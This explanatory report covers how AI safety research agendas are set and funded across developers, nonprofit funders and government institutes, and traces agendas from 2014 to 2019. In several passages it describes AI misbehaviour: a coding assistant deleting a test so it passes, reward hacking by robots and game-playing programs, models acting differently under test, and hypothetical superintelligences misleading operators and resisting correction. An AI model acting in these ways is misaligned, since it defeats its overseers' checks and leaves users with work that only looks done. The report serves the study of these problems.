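# How AI safety research agendas are set, funded and coordinated across companies and nonprofits

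## Who sets AI safety research and what each party controls

AI safety research is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions. Examples include measuring how much a chatbot could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers and building the filter that blocks such a request. Companies, charitable foundations and governments all fund this work, but none of them plans all of it.

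### The basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, a misaligned assistant might satisfy the wording of the request by deleting the test instead of fixing the bug.

Alignment is only part of safety, because an assistant that does exactly what its user wants will also help a criminal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

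Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. A modern model is a very large collection of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody wrote down what any of them is for. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies false statements, then build a monitor that flags it.

A threat model is an explicit account of how harm would come about. For example, suppose a company trains a model by rewarding the answers that human reviewers like. The reviewers miss subtle errors, so the training rewards well-hidden errors along with correct work. Later the company relies on the same model to check its security software. Each step raises a research question, such as how to help reviewers catch more errors, or whether a hidden error leaves a trace inside the model. A threat model in which terrorists use a chatbot to design a pathogen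 would lead to different work, mostly on filters, access controls and tests of biological knowledge.

A research agenda is a written choice of problems to work on, with reasons for choosing them and some order or grouping. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. To prevent misuse, it proposes identifying a model's dangerous abilities early, then restricting and monitoring access to the model. To address misalignment, it proposes training the model well and adding monitoring and access limits in case the training fails. Interpretability is a supporting technique. A funder most worried about structural risks would need a different agenda.

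### Developers

Developers are the companies that train the most capable models. They own those models, decide who may look inside them, and control the computing power (compute) used to train, study and run them. They probably also pay most of the salaries in safety research. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models.

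The company that develops a model decides who can study its internals. Most outsiders use a model through a website or a paid interface, where they send text and get text back. Studying the internals requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Some companies publish theirs, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so each company's staff can run experiments on its own models that nobody else can.

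### Nonprofit funders

Nonprofit funders can use grants to fund a university group or an independent research organisation to do work that no company has a reason to do, but they cannot give a grantee access to Claude's internals.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It developed as the partner of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The new name came with an effort to attract other donors, who can now pay into its programmes as shared funds. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it funds AI safety because competition leaves the work short of money. It argued that the rewards for making AI more capable come quickly and go to the companies, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall on others. This is a sound argument for funding research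 that would help every developer equally or embarrass one of them. It is weaker where a company needs the work for its own product, and developers do pay for a good deal of safety research.

Several smaller funders recur in the field:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through rounds in which several recommenders judge the applicants.
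- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs some funds of its own.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, mostly backs academic researchers.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools donors' money for gaps that need filling fast.
- The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects.
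- Manifund is an online platform where chosen individuals make grants on their own judgement, in public.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has begun making grants, with AI safety among its subjects. It fits awkwardly here, since its wealth depends on a developer's success.

### Government institutes

Government institutes control grants and sometimes get access to models before their public release. The best resourced is Britain's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office. It has more than 100 technical staff, access to public supercomputers, and arrangements with developers that let it test models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*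 (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models for national security risks, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the latest to sign. The centre's budget is about an eighth of its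 British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The agreements may therefore now yield little that outside researchers can use.

### Convenors

A convenor brings organisations together to agree on priorities, pool money or run joint work. Its power lies in being able to invite them. In the autumn of 2026, King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that about two months later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that runs conferences. Neither the king nor the foundation could have ordered the companies to sign. But signing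 principles is easy, and a host who asked for more might have collected fewer signatures.

The industry's standing convenor is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that began in 2023. Its member companies fund it through fees and supply its board. The Forum's *Our mission* commits it to identifying good safety practice, advancing the science and helping companies, governments and academics share information. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum is also a small funder, because it manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research with money from developers and philanthropists. The British institute is both a government body and a convenor, because it gathers partners for joint grants. The four kinds describe what a party controls, so an organisation can belong to more than one.

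### One idea on its way through

A hypothetical postdoctoral researcher in Utrecht suspects that AI models behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use because test questions are recognisable. She wants to find the internal signal that appears when a model processes something test-like, suppress it, and run the safety tests again. If the scores fall, the original scores overstated the model's safety.

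The same research idea can start in several places. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic might have it and, with a manager's approval, start work within days. Staff at the AI Security Institute might reach it from a question on the institute's published list of research areas about how reliably AI systems behave as intended. A funder might name it in a request for proposals, a public call for specific research, in which case a researcher who takes it up is carrying out part of the funder's agenda. Wherever the idea starts, somebody has to decide whether its threat model deserves the effort. For example, they may have to judge whether a model that looks safe only under test is more likely to lead to disaster than a model that thieves copy and sell. Nobody can settle that by experiment in advance, and people who have thought about it for years disagree.

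Next she needs a salary and some compute, and a programme that pools money from several funders would suit her. The UK's AI Security Institute launched one, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Its first round received more than 800 applications and made 60 awards, fewer than one for every thirteen applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Assessors scored every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength, then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers read the full versions. Applications have since closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* page describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. She would have to try the institute's other academic grants, Coefficient Giving or the Survival and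 Flourishing Fund.

Any of these funders ought to ask whether its money would change anything. Developers have an interest in tests that work, and if Google DeepMind would run a study anyway, a grant for the same study would only duplicate it. Developers have less interest in announcing that their own safety scores were too high, so a grant to an outsider might get that finding published. Funders usually can't see a company's plans, so they have to guess what it would do without the grant.

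A grant still does not give the postdoc the access she needs, because her method requires reading and altering activity inside a model, and the paid interface returns only text. She could use an open-weight model, but others could object that her result may not hold for the strongest closed models. She could take a job at a developer, but her employer would have a say in what she published. Or she could work with an external evaluator, an organisation outside a developer that tests its models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Anthropic would presumably decide whether an evaluator could bring her along.

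If the researcher gets access to the model and the scores do fall, publishing her method would let every developer repair its tests. But a company could also use the method to train the signal away and pass her check without improving the model's behavior. She, her funder and whoever lent her the model need to agree beforehand on who decides what to publish and when, because each will have something to lose once the results are in.

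No one is obliged to use the result, and her paper might go unread. Developers could rewrite their tests, the British institute could add her check to its work on unreleased models, and the Frontier Model Forum could recommend it to members. External auditors might also use it to judge whether safety scores mean anything. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

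### Why nobody is in charge

In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards for the most advanced AI and verify that companies meet them. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Two months later, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not joined.

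The industry has not settled on a leader either. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat reported. The planned body would work on standards and testing and would not assign research problems.

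Central planning of AI safety research is difficult because each party owns what it controls. Developers will not give rivals their models, donors choose how to spend their own money, and a government institute works for one government. The parties also disagree about what the danger is, so a central planner would have to overrule some of them.

Agendas still come to resemble one another, partly because people who change jobs take their sense of which problems matter with them. Britain's AI Security Institute says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced her move to vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford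 (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian institutes jointly backed the Alignment Project, so one selection process chose projects for funders that might otherwise have chosen differently. Researchers also study the models they can get, so a developer that opens one model and closes another influences what outsiders work on without giving them any instructions.

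Published lists of priorities, such as Google DeepMind's agenda and the British institute's set of questions, also shape what researchers propose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of the evidence on AI risks, written by dozens of authors, that gives governments and funders a common source to cite. Applicants read such documents before writing their proposals, and they have strong reason to present an idea as an answer to one of the institute's questions, even if they came up with it independently.

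## How safety agendas were drawn up and paid for, 2014 to 2019

Today's AI safety agendas descend from lists of problems published between December 2014 and November 2018, years before ChatGPT. The most admired AI systems of that time played Go and Atari games. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. The lists therefore take their examples from robots and arcade games, which differ from current systems. But much of their vocabulary is still in use, and some of the people who wrote them went on to positions of power. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the best-known list, now runs Anthropic.

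### MIRI's mathematical agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced its agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), who both worked at MIRI, assumed that somebody would eventually build machines smarter than people, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Such a machine would have reasons to take resources from people, mislead its operators and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers found a way to remove those reasons.

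They also thought testing could never show such a machine to be safe. In their example, researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this design.

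So they wanted theory first, and they took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but the description tells a programmer what a practical shortcut is supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something equivalent for general intelligence, and they divided the work into six topics:

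- Realistic world models. Textbook theory treats an agent (a program that acts to reach goals) as standing outside the world it learns about, but a real program runs on hardware inside that world. Theorists also tend to score an agent by the signals it receives, which gives it a reason to seize control of its own sensors. Suppose the goal is instead to make more diamond. The designers think of diamond as an arrangement of atoms, and they would need a way to locate it in a machine's model of physics that might not contain atoms at all.
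- Decision theory. Two identical copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Betrayal pays better whatever the other copy does, so standard causal reasoning recommends it. Yet the copies are bound to choose alike, and both would do better by cooperating. It is unclear how a program should reason here, and even less clear if the other program matches it only 98% of the time.
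- Logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. With a complicated enough contraption of ramps and levers, a person can know every part and still have no idea where the ball will come out.
- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A program that builds a smarter successor cannot predict the successor's every move, or the successor would be no smarter. It needs general grounds for trust. The natural argument is that the successor reasons in the same way and that this way of reasoning is sound, but logicians showed in the 1930s that a formal system which accepts such arguments about itself becomes inconsistent.
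- Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. In the toy version, a designer wants a program that shuts down when somebody presses a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.
- Value learning. Suppose a designer labels many scenes of happy people as good. The program may conclude that human-shaped puppets with happy faces are just as good. The designer needs a program that notices what its examples leave open and asks about it.

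MIRI later retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and packaged it with an annotated bibliography and a supporting paper on each topic, so a mathematician could go from the overview to an open problem in an afternoon.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they chose these topics because the work could start at once, would help with alignment in particular, had attracted few other researchers, and could not safely be left to later AI systems. They considered program verification, the mathematical proof that software does what it should, crucial, but left it out because an active community already studied it. Funders now call a lack of existing work on a problem its neglectedness.

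They had more trouble with their test of whether the work helped alignment in particular. They admitted that progress on decision theory or logical uncertainty might make it easier to build intelligent machines in general, but argued that it would help much more with building safe ones. They supported this with the chess analogy, not measurements, and it is hard to see what measurement could have settled the question in 2014.

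Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind later raised a different objection in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They pointed out that even with a complete set of solutions, someone would still have to transfer them to working systems. MIRI had bet that concepts developed for ideal agents would apply to whatever machines people eventually built, but its agenda included no step for checking whether that bet was failing.

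### Puerto Rico and the first grant round

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies and people who worried about superintelligence. The institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI beneficial and avoiding its pitfalls. About 8,600 people had signed it by the following year. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the accompanying list of research priorities with Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. These priorities were much broader than MIRI's, covering short-term and long-term questions in several disciplines.

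In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which ran an open competition for the money. In July it announced about $7 million for 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, added about $1.2 million so that the institute could fund more of the strong proposals. The average award was less than $200,000, enough to support a student or a postdoc for a while but not to start a research centre. The institute's website had also introduced its audience to MIRI's ideas in March, through a guest post called *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), but the competition was open to people with quite different ideas.

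One of the grants supported Paul Christiano, a Berkeley researcher who had written a technical report for MIRI on reasoning under logical uncertainty. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper in a very different style.

### Concrete Problems and its cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was a collaboration between researchers at four institutions. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research teams. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, which was about six months old and still a pure nonprofit. Musk was also among OpenAI's founding backers.

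"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of real-world AI systems. It argues that talk of superintelligence was often needlessly speculative, and that ordinary machine learning already had problems that would grow as systems became more complex and autonomous. It groups five such problems by where the designer goes wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, may have the right objective but no practical way to check it often, or may have the right objective but a system that learns badly. The paper illustrates all five with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

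The first problem is avoiding negative side effects. A robot has to move a box across a room, and there is a vase in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but can't list every fragile thing in a building. The designer could instead penalise any change from the room's starting state, but the robot would then have a reason to stop everybody else from changing anything. It works better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, though stopping suddenly can also cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The suggested experiment was a toy room with vases rearranged at random each time, to test whether a program could learn to avoid them without being told to.

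Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues proposed about ten partial defences, including a "trip wire", a loophole that the designer deliberately leaves open and monitors. They acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

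The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designer knows what good work looks like but checking it often is impractical. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray mobile phone. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but constant questions would be a nuisance. Researchers would study how much a system can learn by combining rare, careful judgements with imperfect signals that are easy to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible. A first experiment would be to reveal the reward in only 10% of training runs and measure how much learning slows down.

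Safe exploration means keeping a system from causing serious harm while it learns. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it must not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers often handle this with a fixed rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. That works if they can foresee the few things that may go wrong, which they probably can't for a system that runs a power grid. For such cases, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed methods such as practising in simulation or exploring only where the worst mistake is reversible.

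The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. Cleaning methods that the robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, and a robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. Such mistakes are dangerous because the system makes them confidently. Amodei and colleagues proposed testing for this by training a speech recogniser on clean recordings, then checking whether it could estimate its own accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

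"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that safe exploration already had a large literature, while side effects had hardly any. Its contribution was to describe five problems in the language of machine learning and give each an experiment that a graduate student could start the next week. It accurately described MIRI's work as more philosophical and as paying little attention to modern machine learning. It listed misuse, security and transparency as related subjects but did not cover them. Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda treats misuse as prominently as misalignment, so much of what developers now count as safety research was missing from the most influential list of 2016.

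### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI had meanwhile begun a second line of work for people who thought that advanced AI would grow out of existing methods. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, all four of them MIRI researchers, set out eight problems:

- noticing when the training examples leave a case undecided
- imitating people who are doing difficult tasks
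- training a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge it
- giving a system goals about the world instead of about its own sensors
- learning concepts that exclude strange borderline cases
- measuring and limiting side effects
- getting a system to stop once it has done well enough
- removing incentives to manipulate people or hoard resources

Taylor and colleagues explained the first problem by retelling a story about an American army project to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The classifier did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The story may be a legend, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar failure in his own laboratory, where a program learned to tell insects apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. The researchers wanted a system that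 would notice that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask for clarification.

Taylor and colleagues pointed out that this is nearly the same problem as distributional shift. They credited some of their topics to conversations with Christiano, which explains the overlap. Amodei and colleagues would have welcomed a method that made a speech recogniser better at indicating when it might be wrong, whereas Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system would, after a certain point, make no significant mistakes. They also rejected any method that worked only because the system had not found some strategy. These demands are sensible if one expects machines much cleverer than their designers, but almost no existing method could meet them, and a researcher who held to them would have had little to report for years.

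### Two developers write one paper

In 2017 researchers at rival companies ran a joint experiment on the oversight problem. Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, worked with Tom Brown and with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how they trained programs without giving them any score. A person watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the first program was trained to behave in ways the reward model rated highly.

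The calculation resembles the Elo ratings that rank chess players. If R1 and R2 are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, then

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired reviewer can get even an obvious comparison wrong.

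With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. It taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although nobody knew how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip. Results were more mixed on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The programs learned a great deal in most of the games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

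The experiment also produced reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, prolonging the same rally endlessly. Continued feedback during training largely prevented this. Within a year of *Concrete Problems*, two of its five problems had an experimental result that others could build on. Christiano and colleagues thanked both employers for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". Learning from such comparisons later became a standard part of training chatbots.

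### DeepMind's three categories

DeepMind's safety researchers were already turning such lists into tests. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), they built a set of tiny simulated worlds, each designed to expose one safety problem. They classed side effects and reward hacking (which they called reward gaming) as specification problems, and safe exploration and distributional shift as robustness problems. They tested two standard learning algorithms, which learned to collect the visible reward quite well but failed on the specification problems. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with those problems.

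In September 2018, the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical safety into specification, robustness and a third category, assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, adopted this division. It defined specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does before and during operation.

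For the cleaning robot, a reward that ignores vases is a specification problem, and bathing the cat is a robustness failure. Assurance covers a log that shows the building manager what the robot did at night and a switch that reliably stops it. This third category changed what counted as safety research. Amodei and colleagues had listed transparency as a neighbouring subject, but studying the inside of a model now fell under one of the three main branches.

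The three-category division spread easily, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used it in an overview of the field. It probably spread so easily because researchers could accept all three categories without deciding which problem to work on first, or whether solving any of them would be enough.

### Reward modelling as a plan

Two months after the blog post, Leike and colleagues published a paper that committed much more firmly to one approach. They proposed extending the 2017 method of learning a reward from human feedback to any task. All of them were permanent DeepMind staff except David Krueger of the Mila institute in Montreal, who did the work during an internship at DeepMind.

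The paper begins with two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, much as it can learn to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The paper supports the second with an example from computer science, where checking a proposed round trip through a network of cities is quick but finding one can take extremely long. Most theorists believe this gap is real, but it is unclear how far it applies to tasks such as judging a business plan.

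Some results are too hard for an unaided person to judge, so the plan uses the method recursively. Training a program to write fantasy novels, for example, could require feedback on thousands of novels, more than anyone could read. The developer therefore first trains simpler assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development, then uses their help to give feedback on the novels. Each generation of assistants helps to train a more capable one.

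Leike and colleagues said it was an open question whether errors grow from one program to the next. If an assistant overlooks an aspect of the novel, the next program may handle that aspect in any way that earns reward, and the reader, who sees only summaries, may never find out. They hoped that other assistants could be trained to look for omissions.

Five challenges stood between the plan and success, and each could block it:

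- the amount of feedback might be unaffordable
- the reward model might fail in situations it had not seen
- the program might find loopholes in the reward model
- some outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone, must not happen even once during learning
- the program might behave badly even with a correct reward

Leike and colleagues matched these challenges with ten approaches, such as continuous feedback or training against an adversary. Their most worrying evidence about loopholes came from an earlier Atari experiment, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new program to score well on it. The program's score from the reward model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues called this kind of gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their overall approach.

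Of the five documents, this one comes closest to a plan that could be publicly shown to fail, because it states assumptions that experiments can test. It nevertheless describes itself as a set of research questions and does not promise that carrying it out would produce aligned systems. It covers only one system and one user, and sets aside the question of whose preferences count.

They also required that an aligned system cost no more and perform no worse than an unaligned one, so that nobody would have a reason to build an unaligned system. This requirement suits a company that plans to sell what it builds or worries about less careful competitors. But a safety method that meets it is also likely to improve products, as learning from human feedback did.

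### The large grants

The largest sums of the period went to institutions and were not tied to a list of research problems. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Russell and his colleagues were studying a game in which a person knows what she wants and a robot has to learn it while helping her. Leike and colleagues doubted that this could work as a method, because people rarely know all their own preferences, but they adopted the idea that a machine should work towards a goal it is still learning. A university centre could train many doctoral students, which neither MIRI nor a three-year project grant could do.

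Companies also formed a joint body, the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in September 2016. It invited nonprofits and academics to discuss good practice with the companies, and its programme covered safety along with fairness, jobs and other subjects. It was the industry's first permanent body for bringing these groups together, and in that respect a predecessor of the Frontier Model Forum. It did not coordinate the research described here, and the companies' scientists wrote joint papers without its help.

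In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid as $10 million a year for three years. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything in its mission. OpenAI had asked for funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and more thought about future policy.

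Open Philanthropy said openly that it was paying for a relationship with OpenAI. It noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing AI, and that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI as widely as possible. But it reasoned that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any organisation that worked only on reducing risks. It expected to learn more from being inside OpenAI than from supporting any single line of research. Because OpenAI had other large sources of money, the grant would not make it too dependent on one donor.

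The announcement ended by disclosing that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two most important companies of their kind. The announcement described no step to keep the two men out of the decision, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Few people understood the subject in 2017, so some ties between a funder and its grantees were hard to avoid, but these were unusually close. Disclosing them allowed outsiders to discount Open Philanthropy's judgement but did not make it more independent.

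Critics responded quickly. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The Berkeley centre had received less than a fifth as much. He argued that OpenAI did not need the money and was really getting an endorsement as a safety organisation, while Open Philanthropy got a board seat. His account and Open Philanthropy's can both be true. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but that did not show whether a single board member could change the company's course. Its test for renewing the grant, whether its involvement was "tangibly helping", was also loose enough to allow a generous judgement.

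### Who did what

The agendas differed in what they took for granted and therefore in whom they could recruit.

| Agenda | Starting assumption | Unit of work | Who could do it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Theory must be ready before smarter-than-human machines arrive | A mathematical problem to define or solve | People trained in logic, probability or decision theory | MIRI, from donations |
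| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Ordinary machine learning already has accident problems that will grow | A small experiment | Machine-learning researchers and their students | Google, OpenAI and universities, with a Future of Life Institute grant for Christiano |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Advanced AI will grow out of machine learning and will find any loophole | A training method with a strong guarantee | Machine-learning theorists | MIRI, from donations |
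| Ortega and Maini, 2018 | Every technical safety problem fits one of three categories | A problem to classify | Anyone in the field | DeepMind |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Systems can learn intentions, and judging is easier than doing | An experiment with a learned reward | Reinforcement-learning researchers, mostly at developers | DeepMind |

Nobody assigned the roles that organizations took in AI safety research between 2014 and 2019. MIRI did mathematical research that no company would fund. OpenAI and DeepMind ran most of the experiments with learned rewards because they employed the best reinforcement learning researchers. Universities supplied students and some independent projects. The Future of Life Institute made small grants for many ideas, and Open Philanthropy made large grants to back a few institutions and their leaders.

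Coordination, where it existed, depended on a small circle of acquaintances. Christiano wrote for MIRI in 2014, held a Future of Life Institute grant from 2015, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* from Berkeley, led the 2017 experiment from OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Amodei and colleagues thanked Karnofsky and Jessica Taylor of MIRI for helpful discussions. These ties made it easy to share ideas across rival employers, and without them the 2017 paper might not have existed. Agreement among several agendas on a problem was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the authors had been talking to each other.

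Access to a company's models mattered much less than it does now. Christiano and colleagues trained an Atari-playing program for about a day on a machine with one graphics card, rented for about $700 a month. They estimated that one game required about $25 of computing and about $36 of human feedback at the American minimum wage. A doctoral student could have repeated the experiment without a company's permission.

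## Writing a research agenda

An agenda can now direct tens of millions of dollars, so its writers need to show how they got from a danger to a list of problems. They state their threat model, then their assumptions about how and how soon advanced AI will arrive. They break the threat into research problems, test each one for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and choose a format. Finally, they say which events would make them change the list.

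Few published agendas include all of this. Four from 2025 and 2026 cover most of it between them:

- Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals in 21 research areas, with roughly $40 million to spend over five months.
- Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which has 30 authors, describes the company's own plan.
- Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, lists problems that the company would like outsiders to study.
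- Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) accompanies a call for proposals from universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research organisations.

### The threat model

A useful threat model rules some work out. Google DeepMind considers only risks that could significantly harm humanity, and it groups them by who intends the harm, because stopping a hostile user takes different methods from stopping a hostile model. It leaves out mistakes, such as an AI system burning out a power line because it did not know the line needed repair. It argues that ordinary testing and gradual release should catch most mistakes, and that they are much less likely to be catastrophic. It also leaves out structural risks, which arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. A developer can't do much about these because addressing them often takes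 new norms or institutions.

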